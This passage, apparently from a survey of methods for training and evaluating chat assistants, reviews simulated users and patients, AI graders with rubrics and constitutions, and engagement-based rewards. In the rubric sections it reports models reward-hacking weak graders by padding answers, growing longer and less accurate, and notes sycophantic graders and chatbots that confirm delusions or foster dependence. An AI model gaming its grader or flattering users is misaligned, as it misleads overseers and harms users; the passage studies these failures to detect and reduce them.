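The participants, mostly English speakers in the United States, were also acting. They followed written instructions, and none had a real flight to catch. People with something to lose may be even less patient, so the true gap could be wider.

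An average can also hide a lack of variety. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 22 prompted models and two trained simulators with real WildChat users on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. An AI model described how each user made requests, responded, gave background and so on. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them:

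JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) / M(c))

P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of real and simulated conversations in group c, and M(c) is the average of the two. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the shares match in every group. It rises when a simulator leaves out common behaviour or adds behaviour that people rarely show.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
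|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on logs | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

UserLM-8b's scores may overstate its quality because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. In the combined rows, the researchers chose one of the two simulators at random for each conversation. This helps when the simulators have different faults. Combining Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved alike, gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

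Combining simulators takes little effort and is worth trying, but the results are still far from real users. In coding, even the best combinations in the table are about eight times as far from real users as real users are from one another, and in writing, about twenty times. In the coding conversations, Gemini rarely produced the terse messages and blunt orders that real users write, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users mostly leave out.

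### Whether the simulator affects the finished assistant

An unrealistic simulator could still train a good assistant. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators, keeping the graders and training method fixed. They then randomly assigned each of 283 participants a type of writing, such as a blog post or personal statement, and the participants picked a specific topic from a list. Each person worked with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better answer each time.

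People preferred the assistant trained with the log-trained simulator to the original assistant in 58.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). They preferred the assistant trained with the plain prompted simulator to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the log-trained simulator 57.3% of the time.

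A developer who tested each assistant only with its own simulator would have missed this. The graders' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, show why:

| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the plain prompted simulator | Trained with the log-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Log-trained | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another log-trained simulator, new to all three | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

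The assistant in the third column had learned to handle one narrow kind of user. It gained 20 points with the simulator it was trained with, but its scores with unfamiliar simulators rose much less, and people could not tell that it had improved.

Better prompts reduced the problem but didn't solve it. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the plain prompt beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9% and random traits to 61.3%, while the log-trained simulator raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model for the prompted simulator brought no significant gain, but increasing the log-trained simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0%.

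The benefit was greatest in creative writing. There was no significant difference in maths or coding, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who asks. Participants also chose what they liked at that moment, so some of the preference could reflect the kind of flattery that wins approval in other settings.

Zhou and colleagues reached a less favourable view of trained simulators. UserLM-8b did poorly as an airline or shop customer, and sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The two findings are compatible because Suh's simulated users only had to pursue a general goal, while Zhou's had to follow detailed instructions, which small models trained on logs do badly. A log-trained simulator is the better choice for open-ended conversation, provided the users in the logs resemble the product's own. For a detailed scenario, such as a customer who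 must not reveal a booking number until asked, a capable prompted model is probably more reliable.

### Simulated patients

When the simulated user is ill or in distress, errors in simulation matter most, and so does the protection that simulation offers real people. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing systems that show some of the ways clinicians can contribute to such a simulator. Patient-Ψ builds each patient around a map, taken from cognitive behavioural therapy, of how the person's beliefs, emotions and behaviour affect one another. In Roleplay-doh, an expert comments on a simulated patient's replies in ordinary language, and the system turns the comments into rules. For example, if a counsellor objects that real clients don't accept advice so quickly, the system checks later replies against that rule and rewrites them to follow it.

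*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated patients on research on real ones. An earlier survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence had identified five types, from young adults with few other problems to people with severe, long-standing illness. The researchers wrote a version of each type at three stages of readiness to change, making 15 simulated patients.

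Each simulated patient has ten hidden scores from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness and craving. When the AI therapist sends a message, the simulator interprets it using the patient's beliefs, updates the scores, records a reason, chooses a way of coping and then replies. For example, a patient who believes he is beyond help may hear advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand. His hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5, and he answers, "Easier said than done."

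To check these simulated patients, the researchers had each one fill in standard clinical questionnaires. The answers closely matched the assigned scores, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness, but since the simulator had been given these scores, this shows only that it followed its instructions. Nine evaluators (six psychology professionals and three graduate students) then read transcripts and rated their realism at 3.77 out of 5 overall. They gave 3.47 to the statement that the patient could be mistaken for a real one.

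Steenstra and colleagues ran 369 therapy sessions between simulated patients and six AI agents, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Some agents confirmed patients' delusions or failed to calm a suicidal patient. For each crisis, an AI grader checked whether the agent had asked about the danger, tried to reduce it, recommended emergency services and sought human help. Finding these failures in sessions with real patients would have exposed those patients to them.

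The same system writes a diary of each simulated patient's following week, which can include a relapse or a suicide attempt. A developer can use these entries to help choose which answers to examine more closely, but not to estimate how many real patients would relapse, because the entries are only a language model's account of what might happen.

### When a convincing patient is still wrong

Experts often find individual simulated patients believable. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 patients with GPT-4o and asked participants to tell the simulated patients' responses from those of real patients. The participants recognised the simulated responses less often than they would have by guessing.

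Expert interviews are a harder test because experts can probe for contradictions. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of the same 30 cases. They flagged at least one error in 16 of the 30 interviews when the model played the raw case, and in 4 when it worked from a specially prepared profile. The study does not claim that the better version is equivalent to a real patient. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), most of the clinicians who interviewed simulated patients called them moderately realistic. One simulated patient mentioned drinking wine although its profile listed no alcohol use, a small error that would spoil a test of medication advice.

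Neither kind of test shows whether simulated patients differ from one another as real patients do. *The Average Patient* (2026) examined this using 17 models and psychiatric questionnaire answers from eight groups of real people. Two people can have the same depression score but different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in everything, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate. But the models gave nearly every simulated patient a moderate amount of every typical symptom.

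When models simulated patients answering depression and anxiety questionnaires, at least 99% of their responses reported every symptom, leaving aside suicidal thoughts, compared with 47% to 62% of real people with the same total scores. Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total.

People faking an injury came closer than the models to answering like injured people. One of the datasets included 39 healthy students who had been promised a tuition discount if they could pass as injured. They answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same scores. No model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often.

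This uniformity weakens any test that uses such patients. A chatbot that assesses depression has to notice which symptoms a person does not have, and these patients have nearly all of them. Telling the model to be more varied helped only partly. Giving it a real person's item-by-item answers to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews.

Simulated patients also recover too fast. Hoang and colleagues compared seven models with reference conversations about depression. More than 40% of the people stayed stuck on their problem throughout the first 16 turns, whereas the simulated patients began moving on by about the third. The simulated messages were also longer, averaging 64 to 319 words depending on the setup, compared with 18 for the human ones. Real therapy recordings are private, so the reference conversations came from actors and crowdworkers, which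 makes them an imperfect standard. But 20 mental health professionals made similar criticisms, finding the less realistic patients too articulate and too ready to propose solutions.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. If a developer tests for this with a simulated patient who cheers up after four messages, the developer will probably find nothing wrong. The simulated patient has to stay in despair for as long as some real people do, and the developer should read some of the transcripts to confirm that it did.

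### A checking procedure

Before relying on a simulator, a developer should compare it with people, test the assistant on a different simulator, and then confirm the main result in a small human trial.

To check a simulator, the developer compares it with real conversations that weren't used to build it, preferably from different users. The developer gives the simulator the same goals as the people in those conversations, then compares how long the messages are, when information is revealed, how often the user objects and how varied the behaviour is. The developer also needs a second set of human conversations as a baseline, because two groups of people never match perfectly either.

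Matching the average is not enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones with people, but on 90% and 40% with the simulator. If there are equally many of each, both averages are 65%. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide tasks into bands by difficulty and average the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of tasks:

error = Σ (nb / N) × |sb − hb|

Here nb is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and sb and hb are the success rates with simulated users and with people. The example gives an error of 0.10. In the study, separate groups of people differed from one another by 0.081 on average, and the simulators in the main comparison differed from people by 0.096 to 0.220.

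The next check is to test the trained assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. The new simulator should have a different origin, because two prompted models from the same family are likely to have the same faults. A large drop in the assistant's score, like the one from 88.5 to 72.9 in Suh's experiment, suggests that the assistant has adapted to the particular simulator it was trained with.

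A simulator also needs to be tested with an assistant that behaves differently from the one in its training data. If it learned from people talking to a competent assistant, it may not accurately imitate how they react to a bad one. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of shopping assistants, proposes this test. The test has to be repeated while the assistant is being trained, because the assistant's behavior keeps changing and may stop resembling anything in the logs.

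For the human trial, the developer recruits people who know they will be talking to an experimental system, agree to the use of their conversations, and can stop at any time without losing pay. These participants don't need to repeat every simulated test. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set that covers each subject and includes easy and hard tasks, to check whether the systems rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. If simulated users prefer version A and people prefer version B, the simulator is unfit for choosing between versions, even if its messages are lifelike.

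The trial doesn't have to be large. If people truly prefer the new version 58% of the time, about 300 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting it. Choices by the same person are not independent, so 60 people who choose five times each provide less information than 300 people who choose once. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people for each pair of assistants, and each person made at least five choices.

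A developer should not recruit people in acute crisis for such a trial. Clinicians can interview the simulated patient, and people who have recovered can say what it gets wrong, but neither check shows how someone in crisis would respond to the new chatbot. Results with simulated patients are therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. A chatbot that encourages a simulated patient to stop taking medication has a fault that needs fixing, but one that passes every test may still have faults that would appear only with other patients.

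### What simulated users inherit

Simulators trained on chat logs raise a consent problem even though no real person takes part in the simulated conversations, because they learn from real people's messages. A woman who mentioned her miscarriage to a chatbot may have agreed to help improve its answers without imagining that another model would learn to write as she does. The simulator could also repeat some of her words, since it is built to produce what users type. As with other trained models, deleting her conversation would not remove what the simulator had already learned from it.

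Consent also affects whom the simulator resembles, because the training data excludes people who opted out or never used the product. The simulator also becomes outdated as people learn what to expect from chatbots. Suh's simulator was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none later than May 2024.

A prompted simulator doesn't use the product's logs but relies on the model's assumptions about people. A model prompted to play a depressed patient or an impatient customer produces its own version of a typical one. If the assistant and the simulator come from the same model, they may share a wrong assumption about what comforts a grieving person, and the assistant will get high ratings for acting on it. A simulator with a hidden state can have the problems of both logs and model assumptions. The one from Naous and colleagues does, because its words come from logs and its opinions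 from Gemini.

Developers can reduce both problems by paying people to hold and rate conversations under a consent form that mentions simulation. Some of those people's conversations can train the simulator, and the rest can test it. Consent also matters for the real symptom profiles that made simulated patients more varied. These profiles are health data, and removing the names does not settle whether the patients agreed to this use. Developers should also record which people and which models each simulator learned from. Otherwise they may unknowingly check one simulator against another that learned from the same conversations.

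## Grading answers with another AI and written rules

Suh and colleagues used AI graders instead of simulated users to judge their assistants. People write a grader's rules, the grader applies them to answers, and its scores become the reward signal. Some rules are general principles for choosing the better of two answers. Others form a scoring list that adds or deducts points for particular things in a single answer.

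### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an Anthropic assistant without any human judgements of which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles instead and called them a constitution. The training went as follows:

1. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
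2. They told the model to criticise its answer under a principle chosen at random, then to rewrite it. They did this four times for each request.
3. A fresh pre-trained model learned to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. That model wrote two new answers to each harmful request. Another model read both, along with a principle, and gave the probability that each was better. One principle favoured whatever "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
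5. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then ran as usual.

Crowdworkers found the finished model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it explained its refusals instead of dodging the question. But the test favoured the finished model because the crowdworkers were told to prefer open explanations to evasive answers, whereas the human training data came from an earlier period when workers had rewarded evasion. Better instructions when that data was collected might have narrowed the gap.

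Too much training made the model add stock reassurance to its answers. When someone asked whether white people were superior, the model rejected the idea but added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The grader was also nearly always close to certain when it wrote out its reasoning first, so Bai and colleagues restricted its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which led to less extreme answers.

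### AI feedback compared with human feedback

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained two copies of a small Google model on the same pairs of answers, using AI verdicts for one and human verdicts for the other. People then judged the answers the two copies produced.

| Task | What people judged | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
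| Summaries | How often they preferred the trained model to the starting one | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation | The same | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Share of answers they called harmless | 76% | 88% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The grader agreed with human verdicts on 78% of summaries, slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which people agreed with one another. But the researchers had kept only the summaries on which people felt confident, so the grader had easier cases. On conversations, it agreed with people only 69% of the time for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness, even with the best instructions. The smallest grader agreed with people on 63% of summaries.

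Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The grader instead scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from old answers and becomes outdated as the language model changes. Direct scoring avoids this but requires calling the grader for every answer.

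### Written rules in current use

According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback began with choices between two answers and later expanded to scoring lists. Developers now also use written rules to test models before release. OpenAI has a general document, the Model Spec, and more detailed guides for sensitive conversations. In October 2025, it made several of the Model Spec's goals more explicit, including that ChatGPT should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress.

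OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to train the model and to grade it. In its automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, a new version of GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. That is a 94% drop in failures, whereas clinicians found a 42% drop. The gap shows how much the choice of judge and comparison can affect a headline result, but it doesn't measure the grader's error, because the clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o and may have read different conversations.

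### Scoring an answer to a lonely user

Suppose a user writes, "You're my only friend, and honestly you're enough." The developer needs a list that a grader can apply the same way every time. The instructions for writing such lists in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) require each item to have a yes-or-no answer, measure exactly one thing, avoid overlap with the others and fit the particular conversation. Four items might look like this:

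| Item | Points | Flattering answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the user may feel lonely | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| States that a chatbot cannot replace human friends | +4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a specific way to contact or meet someone | +5 | No | Yes |
| Encourages the user to rely on the chatbot instead of people | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **−5** | **12** |

The flattering answer reads, "I know how lonely you've been. You don't need people who let you down when you have me." The sound answer reads, "I'm glad talking here helps, and it sounds like you're lonely too. I can't replace a friend, though. Is there anyone you used to enjoy seeing who you could message this week?"

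Dividing each score by the 12 points available gives −42% for the flattering answer and 100% for the sound one. For training, developers often rewrite the penalty as a positive criterion, "does not encourage the user to rely on the chatbot instead of people", worth 8 points. The flattering answer then scores 3/20, or 0.15, and the sound one 20/20, or 1. The sound answer still ranks higher, and every reward falls between 0 and 1.

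Small changes in an item's wording can change whether a reply passes. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who preferred talking to AI. The reply said "you deserve connection with others too" and asked what made these conversations feel easier. It would pass an item on encouraging human contact but fail the third item here, which requires a specific suggestion.

### HealthBench

The best-known large collection of scoring lists is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring items, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*. Each conversation has its own list, with items worth from −10 to +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026),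 an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each item. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with physicians' using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet items. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a grader that marked every item as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

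GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physicians' judgements and got 0.707 for the grader and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. This confirms OpenAI's calculation but includes no judgements from new physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest or most lenient would barely reduce disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding missing details such as the patient's age or medication, but gaps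 of this kind explained only about 3% of the variation.

The judgements cover only 34 items that recur across conversations, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands of items that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Human-level agreement is also less reassuring when the grader is used for training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit any mistake that a single grader makes repeatedly.

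### Scoring lists as training rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such lists could be used to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training favoured the answers with higher grades. In one experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

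| What the grader received | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A list that an AI model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A list that an AI model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' own list | 34.8% |

The lists clearly helped, and AI-written ones were about as good as the physicians' when the AI model had a reference answer to work from. A fixed list of general items, such as "is concise", did worse than lists written for each question. Results were strongest overall when the grader read the whole list and gave the answer a single rating. This worked better than adding up fixed weights, but it doesn't let a developer trace which item lowered an answer's score.

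In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench test, so some of the measured gain could come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The model also improved on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training without lists, and that gain is harder to explain this way.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this form of gaming the feedback in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same kind of model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the items on which the model had newly gained credit. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of the new credit early in training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, the share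 stayed between 15% and 21%.

The graders made similar errors. They gave full credit for a two-part item when the answer contained only one part, counted points that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Splitting "Mentions a friend and a helpline" into two items would help prevent the first error.

Even with the stronger grader, the trained model got worse in ways the lists did not cover. When the panel compared medical answers using the lists, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the lists it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the lists was for including something, so the model could earn points by adding material. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

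*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rubric can miss an error entirely. The researchers inserted single mistakes into medical answers, such as a wrong dose or an unsupported extra diagnosis, and scored both versions. The scores often did not change, although clinicians who reviewed a sample thought that 80% of the mistakes would alter a diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when an item named the specific fact that was wrong. In a separate test with difficult pairs of correct and false answers, removing the fact-checking items raised the share of pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

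### Biases and remedies

An experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that grading lists partly cause the preference for longer answers, so developers can add items that penalize irrelevant or false material. Mahmoud and colleagues propose more such items but did not test them. Developers should also compare answers of similar length. Lee and colleagues found that their improvements on the three main tasks remained after adjusting for length, but on a fourth dataset, neither AI nor human feedback produced a meaningful gain after the adjustment.

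The order of two answers affects which one an AI grader prefers, especially if the grader is a small model. Lee and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results. If a grader gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, a much weaker preference for A than in the first comparison. Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem.

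A grader may also favour its own style, as Wang and colleagues noted of GPT-4. Mahmoud and colleagues chose a panel of graders from several companies because this makes it harder for one model's biases to determine the result. They acknowledge that the panel may still miss the same problems as the graders it checks.

A bias toward answers that agree with the user is harder to remove, because the grader has to read the user's message to judge the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that AI models tend to side with users, and the graders are models of the same kind. A simple check is to reverse the opinion in the user's message, keep the answer the same and grade it again. If the question is purely factual, the accuracy score should not change.

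Narrower questions help both clinicians and AI graders. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a test of AI health assistants, replacing general principles with a structured set of yes-or-no items raised the grader's agreement with six experts from a kappa of 0.43 to 0.79. Farrow and colleagues added items for known types of mistake and checked claims against retrieved sources. These methods caught some of the errors that lists had missed, but both also flagged some of the original answers, so a person needs to review a sample of the flags.

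Developers can also stop training before gaming becomes severe. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the scoring list in view, then measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the list. That probability rises as the model learns what the list rewards. In all four main training runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show when to stop.

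### Who chooses the rules

Like simulated users, AI graders can spare people in crisis and the raters who would otherwise read about suicide all day. The grader applies the same written standard to each reply, and if the standard is wrong, the developer can change it and grade everything again. Outsiders can also criticise published rules, but they can't easily do that with thousands of private ratings. The method does not spare people entirely, since crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts used for Constitutional AI.

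Someone also has to choose the rules and their weights. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as ad hoc and thought that a larger group should revise them. In the example of the lonely user, reducing the penalty for encouraging dependence from 8 points to 2 would raise the flattering answer's total from −5 to +1. Neither penalty is based on evidence. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench because its physicians weighted items without a transparent rationale, and proposes deriving items automatically from clinical guidelines. This could work well for drug doses, but guidelines are less likely to specify how warmly a chatbot should reply to someone who calls it a friend.

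A fixed standard can also be consistently wrong. Williams and colleagues tested filters that had clear instructions but still let subtle manipulation through. Lee and colleagues found results that favoured AI feedback, but still recommended that trained human experts remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

The grader also cannot find out what happened after the conversation. A third reply to the lonely user might read: "You may feel lonely. A chatbot cannot replace human friends. Join a local club." It earns all 12 points, the same as the sound answer, but a user who has just confided in the chatbot might well close the app. To learn which reply helped, the developer would have to know whether the user came back, wrote to an old friend or stopped talking to anyone.

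## Inferring feedback from behaviour, replies and later outcomes

A lonely user who rings an old friend on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to return to give it a thumbs-up. To learn whether the advice helped, the developer has to rely on proxy signals. The table lists these roughly in order of how directly they reflect the user's benefit, starting with the least direct.

| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
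|---|---|---|
| Long sessions and return visits | The user likes the answers | The user depends on the product, or the task took longer than it should have |
| Copying an answer, or asking for a new one | The answer was useful, or it was not | The user copied a mistake to show a friend, or wanted several poems to choose from |
| The next message | A correction names a fault, and thanks mark a success | The user is mistaken, or is only being polite |
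| A later survey | The user knows how things turned out | The people who reply differ from those who don't |
| An observed outcome | The code ran, or the customer kept the purchase | It would have happened anyway |

Signals lower in the table also tend to take longer to arrive and occur less often, so developers are tempted to train on those at the top.

### Time spent and return visits

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described an early attempt to train on engagement. They worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so they took three kinds of label from the app's own records:

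- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user went on to send at least one or two more messages.
- **Retry:** a reply is bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.
- **Stars:** the app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The researchers trained small reward models to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The researchers gave different versions to separate groups of new users for 30 days and measured retention, the share of users still active some days after their first conversation.

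| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to a version with no reward model. If 10 users in 100 would otherwise have stayed for a month, a 30% increase means that 13 did. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the effect is probably real, although the paper is unpolished and still has "X%" in place of one result.

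Session length was a poor guide even to retention, which the company wanted to improve. Avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention about twice as much as choosing replies predicted to keep the conversation going. Length also depends on things unrelated to the answers. Delaying each reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter. The star ratings were little help either, because 84% of them were four stars.

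Irvine and colleagues regarded engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and measured only how people used the app. Their figures would rise equally for a user who enjoys a chat on the bus and for one who has stopped answering friends' messages. The difference matters because heavier chatbot users in the study by Fang and colleagues ended up lonelier, whether or not their chatbot use was the cause.

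An average can also hide where the growth comes from. Suppose 950 of 1,000 conversations last 10 messages and the other 50 last 200, for an average of 19.5. A new version answers ordinary questions faster, so the 950 shrink to 8 messages, but it draws the heaviest users into conversations of 300. The average rises to 22.6, so the developer sees a 16% improvement even though 95% of conversations became shorter.

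The continuation label, which counts a reply as good if the user sends another message, has the same weakness. A conversation with 300 replies yields 299 positive examples, while one that solves the user's problem in a single reply yields only a negative example. Meta's model trained on Love reactions learned to say goodbye too early, but the continuation label would favour the opposite fault, because it counts a reply as bad whenever the user leaves after it.

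Companion products still treat engagement as success, as Meta did in its live tests of AI characters. Developers can reasonably track engagement to find out whether a product is failing, but they should not use it as a reward. They should also count the users who spend several hours a day in conversation, because a rise in their number may be a warning.

### Clicks and edits

Alibaba's shopping assistant shows customers suggested questions to click. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality Over Clicks* that a suggestion can attract clicks even if it contains false information or the assistant cannot answer it. A new product also has few clicks to learn from, whereas one earlier system used more than 20 million records.

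The researchers therefore used clicked suggestions only as starting examples. In the main training, an AI grader scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward. The reward was the product of the three scores, so high scores on two could not make up for a very low score on the third. In a live test, chat activity rose by 6.8% and orders by 8.5%. The comparison version was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding quality instead of clicks.

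Edits contain more information than clicks because they include the correction. When Tencent's code-completion tool makes a suggestion, Dong and colleagues' system records the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system extracts whatever code is now between the two recorded pieces. An AI model trims this to the short piece that the tool should have suggested.

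The method works because the programmer edits the code where the tool can record the changes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter usually pastes it into an email program and corrects it there. The chatbot's developer sees that the user copied the letter but not what they changed afterwards.

### From replies to training pairs

Developers can see what users type next, and those messages often contain complaints. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% as further attempts at the same request with some feedback on the answer, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback.

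Suppose a tenant asks for a summary of her lease and the model writes that she must give one month's notice. She replies, "No, clause 9 says two months." In outline, the method of Jin and colleagues turns this into training data as follows:

1. An AI model classifies her reply as feedback. If she had written "Now translate it into Polish", the reply would count as a new request.
2. The model rewrites its summary with her correction in view.
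3. A reward model scores both versions, and the developer discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower.
4. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Training with DPO then makes the corrected summary more probable in response to her first message, before she has complained.

Jin and colleagues also gave the model a short description of each user's preferences, which an AI model had written from that user's earlier conversations. They compared Llama-3.1-8B trained this way with a copy trained on answers that the model had generated again without seeing its first attempt or the user's feedback.

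| Training | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Answers written again from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Answers rewritten with the user's feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

AI models judged all three tests. In the first, feedback added 5.7 points to the gain from rewriting the answers. In the other two, which use standard questions and no information about the user, feedback added about one point or less. Ten people also compared answers and preferred the feedback-trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

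The researchers kept the users' messages in the training data but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing. A user's complaint could therefore be about a mistake that was not in Llama's answer.

Some methods skip the rewriting. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares how likely the model's original answer is with and without the user's next message in context. With the tenant's correction in context, "one month" becomes a much less likely continuation than "two months". Training moves the model's predictions without the correction towards its predictions with it. The paper reports gains on standard tests after training on WildChat, without losses in other abilities.

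A much simpler approach is to search the user's next message for keywords. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, give −1 for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and up to +1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They reduce the score if the user seems to have changed the subject. The scores help an assistant choose which of a user's stored preferences to apply, without retraining the model. In tests with simulated users, the assistant saved users some effort but completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative. Real people's messages are harder to score because, for example, a sarcastic "thanks for nothing" contains a positive keyword.

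### Why the evidence on replies conflicts

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, partly from the same WildChat data. They hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback, then tested how well GPT-4o-mini could detect it. The model found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

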